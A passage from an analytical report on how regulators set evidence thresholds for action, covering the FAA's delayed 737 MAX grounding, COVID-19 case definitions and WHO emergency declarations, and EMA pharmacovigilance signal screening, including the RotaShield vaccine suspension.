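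If the December estimate was right, the Ethiopian crash had a probability of about one in 85. That could have been chance, but a crash was also much more likely if the estimate was too low. Suppose officials before March 10 had given a 90% chance to the one-in-100 assumption and a 10% chance to the possibility that half of all crews would fail. If half failed, the risk would be 50 times higher, and the chance of at least one crash between October and March would be about 44% instead of 1.2%. A second crash from the same fault would then raise the probability of the worse assumption from 10% to about 80%.

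The calculation depends on the same fault having caused both crashes, which nobody knew on March 11. But officials did know that two new aircraft of the same model had crashed less than five months apart, each within minutes of take-off, and that Boeing had not yet fixed the fault that caused the first crash.

The Independent reports that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office recommended grounding the aircraft during the investigation because the accidents looked similar. One of them drafted a new risk analysis on March 12 that put the fleet risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline, according to the Reuters report *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. An FAA official noted at the time that the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days.

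These figures allow a comparison with December, on the assumption that the new analysis covered all 387 aircraft.

| Estimate | Fleet and period | Expected fatal crashes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 4,800 aircraft, 30 years | 15 | Almost certain |
| December 2018 | About 310 aircraft, 132 days | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| December 2018 | 387 aircraft, 60 days | 0.007 | 0.7% |
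| March 12, 2019 | 387 aircraft, 60 days | 0.29 | 25% |

The March analysis implies a risk about 40 times higher than the December estimate for the same aircraft and period. If the 25% and the factor of 13 describe the same risk, the FAA's limit was about a 2% chance of a fatal crash in 60 days. The December estimate would then be below the limit and the March estimate far above it.

The engineer never finished the analysis, and managers did not review it, because the FAA lacked detailed flight data. The delay in March happened because managers required better data before they would compare the risk with the numerical limit, not because of the limit itself.

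### From "no basis" to a grounding

On March 11 the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data on which to draw conclusions or act. At 6:10 p.m. the next day its acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no other country's regulator had given the FAA data that would justify action.

Other regulators acted without such data. China grounded the aircraft first, on March 11, and Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and several other European countries acted on March 12, and the European Union's aviation regulator extended the ban across the bloc that evening. Canada followed on March 13, a few hours before the United States. The British regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder, while the FAA, which also lacked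 that information, treated the lack as a reason not to ground the aircraft.

The FAA's evidence was more confusing than this contrast suggests. Raw data on the Ethiopian flight reached the agency on March 11, but it was hard to interpret, and AVweb reports that the aircraft's configuration seemed inconsistent with MCAS involvement. Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, also mentions competing data suggesting that different systems were involved in the two crashes. MCAS works only when the wing flaps are retracted, so evidence that they were extended would have been a good reason to doubt the connection.

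Boeing resolved the doubt on the morning of March 13. In an urgent call, its staff showed Bahrami the paths of the two flights laid over each other, and they looked alike. Investigators at the crash site had also found a flap actuator, the part that moves the flaps, in the retracted position. Bahrami went straight to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA did so at 3 p.m., before anyone had read the flight recorders, citing the evidence from the site and "newly refined satellite data".

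### Who has to prove what

The regulators applied different burdens of proof. The FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before it would ground it, while the others wanted evidence that it was safe before they would let it keep flying. The two approaches usually lead to the same decision when there is plenty of data. In the first days after a crash there is very little, so the decision depends largely on which burden of proof the regulator applies.

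A manufacturer must show that a new aircraft model meets the safety rules before the model can carry passengers. After certifying it, the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. Requiring this finding protects airlines from having their fleets grounded over a rumour and gives the public some assurance that a grounding reflects a real danger. NBC San Diego reports that the Inspector General considered the FAA's wait for detailed data in March consistent with its usual practice.

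Requiring proof of safety after every crash would also be expensive. The Lion Air investigators took a year to publish their final report. If regulators grounded a common model for that long after a single unexplained accident, airlines would lose the use of thousands of aircraft that were very probably safe. Accidents can have causes specific to one flight, such as bad maintenance or crew error, and in those cases most of the money spent on grounding the whole model would be wasted.

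That defence works well for an ordinary crash but less well for the 737 MAX in March 2019, because the FAA had found an unsafe condition four months earlier and had said it needed a permanent fix. The case for continuing to fly rested on a reminder to pilots, which was supposed to prevent a second crash. After the Ethiopian crash, the more natural question was whether there was still good evidence that the reminder worked. A short grounding while the FAA interpreted the data would also have been easy to reverse, like the pauses drug regulators order when they suspect a vaccine of causing harm.

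The delay in March probably did less harm than the criticism of it suggests. Assuming again that the engineer's 25% figure covered the whole fleet, the chance of a fatal crash among the 74 aircraft flown by U.S. airlines was roughly one in 500 over the two days, and none crashed. The decisions between November and March mattered more, because the FAA had months to test its assumption about pilots and did not.

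### Changes since the grounding

The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. This time the agency checked the design changes itself, according to HSToday. During the original certification it had handed final approval of MCAS to Boeing, although in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) the FAA told Congress that it "makes all key decisions" about certification.

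According to Flying, the National Academies made 13 recommendations on the risk method, with timelines of 6 to 18 months. The Inspector General made seven more in 2023, and the FAA agreed to all of them. One was to write down how the agency decides whether to ground a fleet when it must act urgently. Another was to check whether the numerical guidelines still meet the agency's needs. For more than a decade, the FAA had not updated its guidance on assessing risk after accidents.

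The FAA has shown some sign of acting faster since then. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded about 171 MAX 9s the next day. It later stopped Boeing from expanding MAX production, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. But a hole in the side of an aircraft is much clearer evidence than a disputed flight path, so the quick response does not show that the agency has changed its burden of proof. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* found that the FAA's processes for catching production problems at Boeing were not effective.

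The FAA also continues to rely on pilots while it waits for a permanent repair. In 2026 the Inspector General examined how the agency had responded to two 2023 incidents in which engine trouble on the MAX caused smoke. The agency had followed its policy, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, but the Inspector General thought pilots needed better guidance and the risk needed further assessment. Boeing was still delivering aircraft that would need the repair later. The FAA accepted the recommendations but defended its review board process, which the December 2018 estimate had also gone through.

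## Early 2020: case definitions and emergency declarations for COVID-19

In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan, China, began treating patients for an unidentified pneumonia. The cause was a new coronavirus, and the disease became known as COVID-19. Health authorities decided whom to test using a case definition, a list of features a patient must have before doctors test, count or investigate the case. In the first weeks of 2020, the definitions in China and the United States required a link to a place or person already known to be a source of infection.

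The FAA had an estimate of the danger from the 737 MAX and could have tested the assumptions behind it. A case definition is harder to correct because it determines which evidence officials collect. If half the patients in a city caught the virus from strangers nearby, but officials test only people who have been to Wuhan, every confirmed case will have a link to Wuhan, just as it would if nobody had caught the virus locally. The result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for or against local spread, but officials could easily take it as proof that they should require the link. Of the four ways a threshold can fail, this is the one where the rule admits the wrong kind of evidence.

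### China's seven definitions

China's National Health Commission issued its first national case definition for COVID-19 on January 15, 2020, and had replaced it six times by March 3. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares the seven versions and estimates how much three of the changes affected reported case counts.

| Version | In force (2020) | Main requirements or changes | Estimated rise in the share of infections detected |
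|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 15–17 | A link to Wuhan or a wet market there, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a full genome sequence matching the virus | – |
| 2 | January 18–21 | Antibiotics need not have failed; a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, could replace sequencing | 7.1 times |
| 3 | January 22–26 | Changes only to the grading of severity | – |
| 4 | January 27–February 3 | A link to any area with reported cases was enough, with two of three types of clinical sign | 2.8 times (from version 2) |
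| 5 | February 4–17 | In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, a scan showing pneumonia could replace a virus test | 4.2 times |
| 6 | February 18–March 2 | The special category for Hubei ended | Not estimated |
| 7 | From March 3 | An antibody test could also confirm a case | Not estimated |

The researchers counted cases by the day symptoms began. They assumed that infections grew exponentially until Wuhan's lockdown on January 23 and changed at a different rate afterwards. They also assumed that each new definition raised the share of infections that doctors detected. They could then attribute to the new definitions any jumps in the count that steady growth did not explain. Because a wider definition also catches people who fell ill shortly before it takes effect, they let each change affect cases in which symptoms began up to ten days earlier.

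Multiplying the three estimates suggests that the fifth definition detected about 80 times as large a share of infections as the first. In Wuhan, doctors eventually confirmed 114 cases in people who had fallen ill by January 1, but Tsang and colleagues estimated that about 11,000 people ill by then would have met the fifth definition. They also estimated that if China had used that definition from the start, it would have confirmed 232,000 cases by February 20, with a plausible range of 161,000 to 359,000, instead of the 55,508 it reported.

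The estimate of 232,000 assumes that China also had enough tests from the start, so the case definitions alone may not explain the difference of about 176,000 cases. Testing capacity was growing in the same weeks, and the second definition allowed PCR as an alternative to sequencing, which had been required. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China*, which used a separate model, estimated that China detected 3.5% of its cases before January 19 and 36.6% afterwards. Both models suggest that detection improved greatly in the second half of January, but neither shows how much of the improvement came from the wording of the definitions.

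Widening a case definition can also make an epidemic seem to grow faster than it does. Before the lockdown, cases in Wuhan seemed to double every 4.5 days, but the doubling time was 8.7 days after correcting for the changes in definition. An official relying on the raw counts would first have underestimated the epidemic's size and then overestimated its growth rate.

The fifth definition mainly helped with a shortage of tests. According to *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China*, the stated purpose of counting untested patients in Hubei was to clear a backlog. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* reports that China recorded 19,198 cases on February 12 and 13. Doctors could now isolate and treat patients without waiting for laboratory results. But some of the untested patients presumably had another kind of pneumonia,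 and isolating them alongside infected patients could have exposed them to the virus. China ended the category once officials considered testing capacity sufficient.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, warned against using the study as evidence of a cover-up. The warning is fair, because early definitions are often meant to help investigators find the source of an outbreak, and for that they want patients who are very likely to have the disease. Officials tracking the spread also need to find mild and unexpected cases. China's mistake was to keep using a narrow definition to track the spread. It also did not publish the first two versions at the time, so outsiders could not see how narrow they were.

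### The California patient

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began with a similar rule. *Demographic, clinical, and epidemiologic characteristics of persons under investigation* (McGovern, Stenger and colleagues, 2021) reports that from January 17, a patient needed a fever, symptoms of a lower respiratory illness, and either recent travel from Wuhan or close contact with a confirmed or suspected case to be tested. CDC's *Update and Interim Guidance on Outbreak of 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), issued on February 1, extended the travel criterion to the rest of mainland China for patients who needed hospital care. A footnote also allowed tests for clusters of severe, unexplained illness regardless of travel.

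By February 23, doctors had diagnosed 14 cases in the United States, not counting people the government had brought home from abroad. Twelve were travellers from China and two were household contacts of confirmed cases (Schuchat, 2020, *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*). The criteria would have produced much the same list if the virus had been spreading unnoticed, so the list was weak evidence that officials had contained the outbreak.

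The first patient to break the pattern was a Californian woman who had not travelled to China or knowingly met anyone with the disease. She fell ill on February 13, entered a hospital in Solano County two days later, and was soon on a ventilator. On February 19 the hospital transferred her to UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, where an infection prevention team reviewed her case on its weekly round of the intensive care unit. Tests for common respiratory infections were negative, and the team asked the county's public health officer for a coronavirus test. *The role of multidisciplinary infection prevention teams in identifying community transmission* (Crabtree and Cohen, 2020), by two of the hospital's doctors, reports that officials refused because she did not meet CDC's criteria, and that CDC agreed to the test two days later.

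Accounts differ on the length of the delay. Crabtree and Cohen date the request for a test to the patient's seventh day in hospital, February 21. But Lubarsky and Simmons, the hospital's senior managers, told staff in a letter on February 26 that the team had asked for a test when she was admitted. CDC said she first appeared in its records on February 23 and that it requested samples that day, according to The Hill's *CDC declined to test new coronavirus patient for days, California hospital says*. If all these accounts are honest, a county or state official probably turned down the request without passing it to CDC. Her test came back positive on February 26.

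CDC's written rule was already looser than the one officials applied. McGovern and colleagues report that on February 12 CDC had added a footnote allowing tests for severe, unexplained respiratory illness regardless of travel history. A woman on a ventilator with no diagnosis seems to fit that description well, but her doctors and whoever refused the test understood the rule to require travel or contact. CDC moved the exception into the main list on February 28, in its *Update and Interim Guidance on Outbreak of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020), after her case had shown why it was needed.

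The refusal delayed testing by two to four days, but most of the known harm came earlier. *Transmission of COVID-19 to Health Care Personnel* (Heinzerling, Stuckey et al., 2020) reports that 121 workers at the first hospital had been exposed to her. Of the 43 who developed symptoms, three tested positive. None of the three had worn the recommended protective equipment, because nobody at that hospital suspected COVID-19 in a patient who reported no travel or contact. At the second hospital, where she was on a closed ventilator, none of the 146 exposed workers is known to have caught it. Faster approval in Sacramento would not have protected the three infected workers. The requirement for a link did the most harm before anyone requested a test, because it made doctors less likely to consider COVID-19.

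The test results changed soon after the criteria did. In McGovern and colleagues' data, 15 of the 420 people with results up to February 12 had no known exposure, and none of the 15 tested positive. From February 13 to 29, 33 of the 124 people with results had no known exposure, and 12 of the 33 (36%) tested positive, compared with about 10% of those with a known exposure. The numbers are small, and the percentages are inflated because laboratories that began testing at the end of the month reported only their positive results to CDC. Even so, having no link to China was clearly no longer a good reason to rule someone out.

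### When did the virus begin to spread in the United States?

The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting samples from people with respiratory illness since November 2018. It did not select people for travel to China, so it could find cases that CDC's criteria left out. In late February 2020 its researchers began testing samples for the coronavirus, and on February 28 they found it in a sample taken on February 24. They then tested older samples. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman et al., 2020) reports that all 5,270 samples from January 1 to February 20 were negative. In the week from February 21, eight of 1,255 were positive (0.6%), and in the following week 29 of 1,862 were (1.6%).

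Genetic evidence suggests that the virus had been spreading around Seattle for three to six weeks before anyone detected it in a person who had not travelled. In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020) compared 455 virus genomes from the state and found that 384 belonged to one closely related group. Because the virus mutates at a roughly steady rate, they could estimate that the group's common ancestor existed around February 2, with a range from January 22 to February 10.

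CDC later found the virus in tissue from two residents of Santa Clara County, California, a woman who died on February 6 and an unrelated man who died between February 13 and 17. Neither had recently been abroad. Jorden and colleagues concluded that limited community spread probably began in late January or early February, at a level too low to show up in emergency department records before February 28.

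*Identification of the first COVID-19 infections in the US* works backwards statistically and estimates that the first American infection occurred in California on December 28, 2019, much earlier than the rival estimate. An isolated infection that early is possible, but the estimate isn't based on a sample containing the virus, so it is weaker evidence than the genomes and stored samples. It also doesn't show that the virus was already spreading widely.

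### The criteria and the shortage of tests

CDC had a good reason to limit testing in February, because tests were scarce. At the start of the month, only its own laboratories could perform them. It began sending kits to public health laboratories that month, but within days some laboratories found they could not get the kits to work properly. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) attributes the failure partly to weak quality procedures and poor oversight. CDC released a working kit in late February, and 35 laboratories in 26 states began their own testing between February 28 and March 2.

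The criteria widened at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from the national case count which change mattered more. The reason for the California patient's delay is clearer. CDC ordered her test on the day it says it learned of her, so a test was available, and she waited because someone thought she did not qualify.

Nationally, the shortage of tests probably limited detection more than the testing criteria did. None of the 5,270 Seattle patient samples from before February 21 was positive, so the true rate among such patients was very likely below about 0.06%. Finding one case by testing everyone in Seattle with a cough would therefore have taken more than 1,700 tests. CDC received samples from only 711 people nationwide between January 17 and February 29. Dropping the criteria in early February would have used up the available tests and found few cases.

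A better option was to reserve some tests for people who did not meet the case definition, starting with patients with severe, undiagnosed pneumonia. CDC had accepted this in principle by February 12, but few people without a known exposure were tested before February 23. Officials could also have regularly tested a sample of patients with ordinary respiratory symptoms. *Rapid Sentinel Surveillance for COVID-19* (Zwald, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Santa Clara County did this in March, after finding a case with no known source on February 27. A small sample in early February would probably have found no cases. By the last week of February, at the rates seen in Seattle, finding each case would have taken about 60 to 160 tests.

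### When a country must report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, a treaty among 196 countries, use a much looser test for reporting an outbreak than China and the United States used for counting cases. Annex 2 of the Regulations asks four questions about an unexplained event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
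- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always require notification. Annex 2 requires neither a laboratory diagnosis nor a minimum number of cases. Systems for reporting suspected side effects of medicines similarly do not require doctors to prove that the medicine caused them.

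On December 31, 2019, Wuhan's health commission announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. The outbreak was clearly unusual, and with a quarter of the known patients severely ill, it was hard to deny that it was serious. Officials could answer yes on both counts without knowing whether the virus passed between people. WHO learned of the outbreak from the public announcement and internet reports, and asked China for information the next day. China replied on January 3 that there were 44 cases.

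Annex 2 relies on the government with the outbreak to answer its questions, and the 24-hour reporting period starts only once that government has assessed the event, however long that takes. Requiring one yes answer instead of two to trigger a report would not solve either problem.

### An alarm with only one setting

After a country reports an outbreak, WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The outbreak must be an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises on the decision. The declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore. In 2020, WHO had no formal level of alarm below or above this declaration.

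WHO's Emergency Committee first met on the new coronavirus on January 22, 2020, and split almost evenly. It met again the next day and still could not agree to recommend declaring an emergency. Its chairman, Didier Houssin, said some members thought it was too early because there were few cases abroad and China was trying to contain the disease. In its statement, the committee also cited the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

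A false alarm can do harm because governments often respond to a declaration by restricting travel and trade, even when WHO advises against it, and this can discourage the next country from reporting an outbreak. Critics had also accused WHO of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out milder than many had feared. The lack of a lower alert level made the decision harder, but not impossible. The committee agreed that the situation was urgent, and no treaty prevented WHO from warning the world in plain language.

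The committee's evidence depended partly on China's case definition. On January 23, China had 557 confirmed cases. If Tsang and colleagues are right that 92% of cases before that date went undetected, the true number was at least about 7,000. By January 30, the confirmed count was 7,711, almost 14 times as high. At the growth rates they estimated for the period before the lockdown, infections would only have doubled in a week. Most of the increase in confirmed cases therefore came from finding and reporting more of the existing infections.

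The committee had an alternative to the official count. On January 22, researchers at Imperial College London published an estimate that about 4,000 people in Wuhan had fallen ill by January 18. They calculated this from the few infected travellers found in other countries and the number of people who flew out of the city. The estimate was very uncertain, but it did not depend on China finding its own patients, and it suggested an epidemic several times larger than the confirmed figures indicated.

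On January 30 the committee recommended a declaration, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made it the same day. In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's member states, judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by January 22. The panel wanted WHO to be freer to act as a precaution. Tedros usually answers criticism of the timing by saying that there were fewer than 100 cases and no deaths outside China when he declared the emergency, so other countries still had time to act.

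The Panel is probably right about the criteria, which require only a risk to other countries, not an epidemic in them. But Tedros has the better argument about the consequences, because governments that did little for weeks after the January 30 declaration would probably not have done much more if it had come on January 22. The Panel itself called February 2020 a lost month because so many governments waited after the declaration. The extra week would still have been valuable to governments prepared to use it, since infections were roughly doubling in that time.

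### The new "pandemic emergency"

On March 11, 2020, WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word got far more attention than the January declaration, although it had no legal meaning under the Regulations. Amendments adopted in June 2024 have since given the word a legal meaning by introducing a higher warning level called a "pandemic emergency", according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. This level applies to an infectious disease that already qualifies as an international emergency and meets four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk of any of these is enough to meet that condition. It must also require stronger international action involving the whole of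 government and society.

The amendments entered into force on September 19, 2025, according to WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025). The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, notes that they apply in most but not all member countries. The United States rejected them in July 2025.

The new level would not have helped the committee in January 2020, because it sits above the existing declaration and the committee had asked for one below it. Members who could not agree on an international emergency would have been unlikely to agree on a pandemic emergency. In 2021 another review committee suggested a lower level, the World Alert and Response Notice, for events that did not yet justify a declaration, but governments left a lower level out of the final amendments. Although a divided committee might settle for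 a lower level when it should declare a full emergency, the committee's only alternative to a declaration in January 2020 was to recommend no formal alert.

Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci (2025), in *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, contrast the 2005 Regulations, which created new duties to detect outbreaks and raise the alarm, with the 2024 amendments, which put more emphasis on equity and solidarity. The South Centre likewise stresses fair access to vaccines, treatments and tests, and says that WHO gains no new powers. The higher alert level, "pandemic emergency", may still help if governments take it more seriously than they took the declaration of January 30. Since the conditions for declaring one include a high risk of harm, WHO does not have to wait until hospitals are full, but its experts will still have to agree on how high the risk is while most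 cases may be uncounted.

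## Vaccine and drug safety: acting on a handful of reports

In early 2020, doctors often could not get a test for a patient who did not fit the case definition, so the illness never became evidence. Drug regulators, by contrast, let doctors, patients and relatives report any illness they suspect a medicine or vaccine of causing, without having to prove the connection. Regulators call this spontaneous reporting.

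Regulators need reports of suspected harm after approval because pre-approval trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a vaccine injures one child in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 vaccinated children will produce about one case, which could easily be a coincidence. The harm becomes noticeable only after hundreds of thousands of children have had the vaccine, and by then the people in a position to notice it are mostly parents and family doctors.

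Many of the illnesses people report after taking a medicine or vaccine would have happened anyway. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which monitors the safety of medicines for the European Union, collects these reports in a database called EudraVigilance. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency received 1.77 million reports in 2025 on medicines already in use, concerning about 1.13 million individual cases. No regulator could restrict a medicine every time it received a report. The European system therefore requires very little evidence at the start and more at each later step.

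### From a suspicion to a recommendation

The steps below come from EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017). Pharmacovigilance means monitoring medicines for side effects. The committee in the table is EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee.

| Step | Who decides | The question | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA or a national agency | Do the reports, studies or journals contain a pattern worth checking? | Screening at least every six months |
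| Validation | The same agency | Is there enough evidence of a possible new causal link to justify further analysis? | – |
| Confirmation | A committee member or national agency responsible for the medicine | Should the committee discuss it? | 30 days |
| Prioritisation | The committee | How urgent is it, and does it need a full assessment? | – |
| Assessment | The committee | Does the medicine cause the harm? | Usually two months for the company's data and two for the review |
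| Recommendation | The committee | What should anyone do about it? | – |

A "signal" in this system is information that makes a causal link likely enough "to justify verificatory action". This standard is equivalent to Pauker and Kassirer's testing threshold. An official who declares a signal is only calling for further investigation.

At validation, staff read the individual reports for details that separate a side effect from a coincidence. They check whether the illness began at a plausible time after the dose, whether it went away when the patient stopped the medicine and returned when they restarted it, and whether it had another likely cause. At prioritisation, the committee considers how severe the harm is, how many people take the medicine, what would happen to patients who stopped taking it, and whether they have an alternative. These judgements are rough estimates of M and F, the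 harm from a miss and from a false alarm. Most of the agencies in the earlier cases never made such estimates explicitly.

Few potential signals reach the committee. In 2025, EMA staff reviewed 1,201 in detail and closed 894 of them (74%) at validation. Only 33 went to the committee, and national agencies sent it another 27. By the end of the year, the committee had recommended new product information for 26 of these 60 signals and routine monitoring for 12. One led to a formal review of the product, and 21 were still open. The proportions seem to have been similar in the committee's first six years, when, according to Citeline, the system assessed 26,000 potential signals and the committee issued 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes.

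The committee can recommend a range of responses. EMA's page *Signal management* lists them, from no action, through requests for more data or a new study, to a change in the product information, a formal review and urgent restrictions. The committee therefore has options between ignoring the reports and banning a medicine, whereas the World Health Organization's experts had to choose between a full emergency and nothing in January 2020.

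Officials can also restrict a product before they finish assessing it. According to Pink Sheet's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance*, in 2025 EMA suspended use in older people of Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, while it investigated 17 reports of serious adverse events. The patients were aged 62 to 89, and two had died. EMA lifted the age restriction that July and advised doctors to give the vaccine only where the risk of infection was significant.

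The system also handles repeated signals better than Prevent did. A decision to close a signal applies only to the evidence available at the time, and EMA expects every organisation to record its decisions and the reasons for them. The reports stay in the database, so a fourth report adds to the previous three. Staff have to remove duplicates, because two reports about the same patient are not independent evidence. In 2025 they checked about 203,000 suspected duplicate pairs.

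A company must pass on a report of a serious reaction within 15 days of receiving it. It has three working days to report an urgent safety problem affecting a whole product. This second deadline is weaker in one respect, because the three days start only once the company has established that the problem meets EMA's definition of urgent.

However, more reporting is not always useful. From February 2018, the EU required some companies to search EudraVigilance and notify regulators of any signals they validated. By December 2025 they had sent 61 separate notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The European Commission dropped the requirement in 2025 because officials had measured how little it produced, which is a rare reason for abolishing a reporting trigger.

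### Screening with the proportional reporting ratio

Nobody can read 1.77 million reports closely, so regulators use statistics to decide which ones to read first. The usual tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction with the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports for the drug that mention the reaction, b is the number of other reports for the drug, and c and d are the same two numbers for all other drugs. For a hypothetical new drug with 200 reports, 8 of them of liver failure, a is 8 and b is 192.

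| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 8 | 192 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 4% of the new drug's reports and 1% of the others, so the ratio is 4. To judge whether this could be chance, analysts calculate chi-squared, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. They would then expect about 2 reports of liver failure with the new drug, but there are 8, which gives a chi-squared of about 18.

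*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed flagging a drug and a reaction for review when the PRR is at least 2, chi-squared is at least 4 and there are at least 3 cases. The invented drug easily meets all three conditions. A single dramatic report would not be flagged, however high its PRR, because the rule requires at least 3 cases.

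Because the ratio compares reports with other reports, not with the number of people taking the drug, a surge in reports of one side effect can hide another. Suppose newspapers write about a rash caused by the new drug, and patients send in 400 reports of it. Liver failure now accounts for 8 of 600 reports, or 1.3%, and the ratio falls from 4 to 1.3. The flag disappears even though the drug's risk to the liver hasn't changed.

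The numbers in the rule are also a compromise. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that very low thresholds produce more flags than staff can investigate, which leaves less time for the real ones, and that very high thresholds delay or prevent the discovery of side effects. If there are too many flags, EMA prefers to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the ratio, since a medicine can cause real harm while increasing a risk only slightly. It also advises each organisation to test its rule on its own database and to retest it as the database changes, which the FAA had not done with its assumption about how pilots would react.

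### How much earlier, and how many empty flags

EMA tested a version of this screening on its own past decisions. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) covers 191 products whose official descriptions gained 532 side effects between September 2003 and March 2007. The researchers classed 405 of these as medically important. They then applied the ratio retrospectively to see when it would have raised a flag. (Their rule required at least 3 reports and a ratio whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly above 1.)

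The screening would have flagged 217 of the 405 side effects (54%) before regulators noticed them by other means, with an average lead of 2.45 years. It would have flagged 79 later than the other methods did and missed 109 during the study. The researchers concluded that screening should supplement older methods, such as reading case reports and journals.

It would also have produced 1,561 flags to evaluate, or about seven for each side effect found earlier. This measures workload rather than false alarms, because some of the flags concerned real side effects that other methods had caught first. Evans and colleagues, who counted differently, screened British reports on 15 heavily reported new drugs and got 481 flags. Of these, 70% were side effects already known, and 13% probably came from the disease that the drug was treating. Only the remaining 17%, about 80 flags, needed a closer look.

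Whichever count is used, most flags lead to nothing. That would be intolerable if each one grounded an airliner or barred someone from flying. But a drug or vaccine flag takes an analyst only some hours of reading, and about six wasted evaluations seem acceptable in exchange for learning about a serious side effect two years sooner.

### The rotavirus vaccine, July 1999

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Regulators licensed RotaShield, the first American vaccine against it, on August 31, 1998. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, the agency recommended on July 16, 1999 that doctors suspend its use. CDC had 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. All 15 recovered, but eight needed surgery to correct the blockage, including one who had 18 centimetres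 of bowel removed.

The number of reports was not alarming in itself. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares the reported cases with the number expected by chance. Before the vaccine existed, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infants per year. The weeks following the roughly 1.5 million doses given add up to about 29,000 years of infant life. At the earlier rate, chance alone would produce about 15 cases in that time, and CDC had reports of 11.

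Doctors do not report every illness that follows a vaccination, so vaccinated infants may have looked slightly safer than others only because some cases went unreported. If doctors reported fewer than three quarters of the cases, the true number was above 15. Three quarters would be a very high reporting rate for a voluntary system.

CDC had other reasons for concern. In the trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated children had developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it had led the manufacturer to list the condition as a possible side effect and CDC's advisers to ask for surveillance. Of the 15 infants in the reports, 12 fell ill between three and seven days after a dose. Parents are more likely to blame a vaccine for an illness that comes within days, so this clustering is weaker evidence than it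 looks. But the timing was consistent with the trials, where three of the five cases had come six or seven days after a dose.

CDC also looked for cases in hospital records, which do not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine.

| Source | Cases within a week of a dose | Rate per 100,000 infant-years |
|---|---|---|
| New York hospitals before the vaccine | – | 51 |
| Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group | 1 | 314 |
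| Minnesota | 3 | 292 |

The two rates among vaccinated infants are similar and about six times the New York figure, but they are based on only four cases in total. In the Californian data, the estimated risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that of unvaccinated infants, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50, so the data were consistent with no added risk. If the two rates had held nationwide, there would have been 80 to 90 cases in the week after a dose, and doctors would have reported about one in eight of them.

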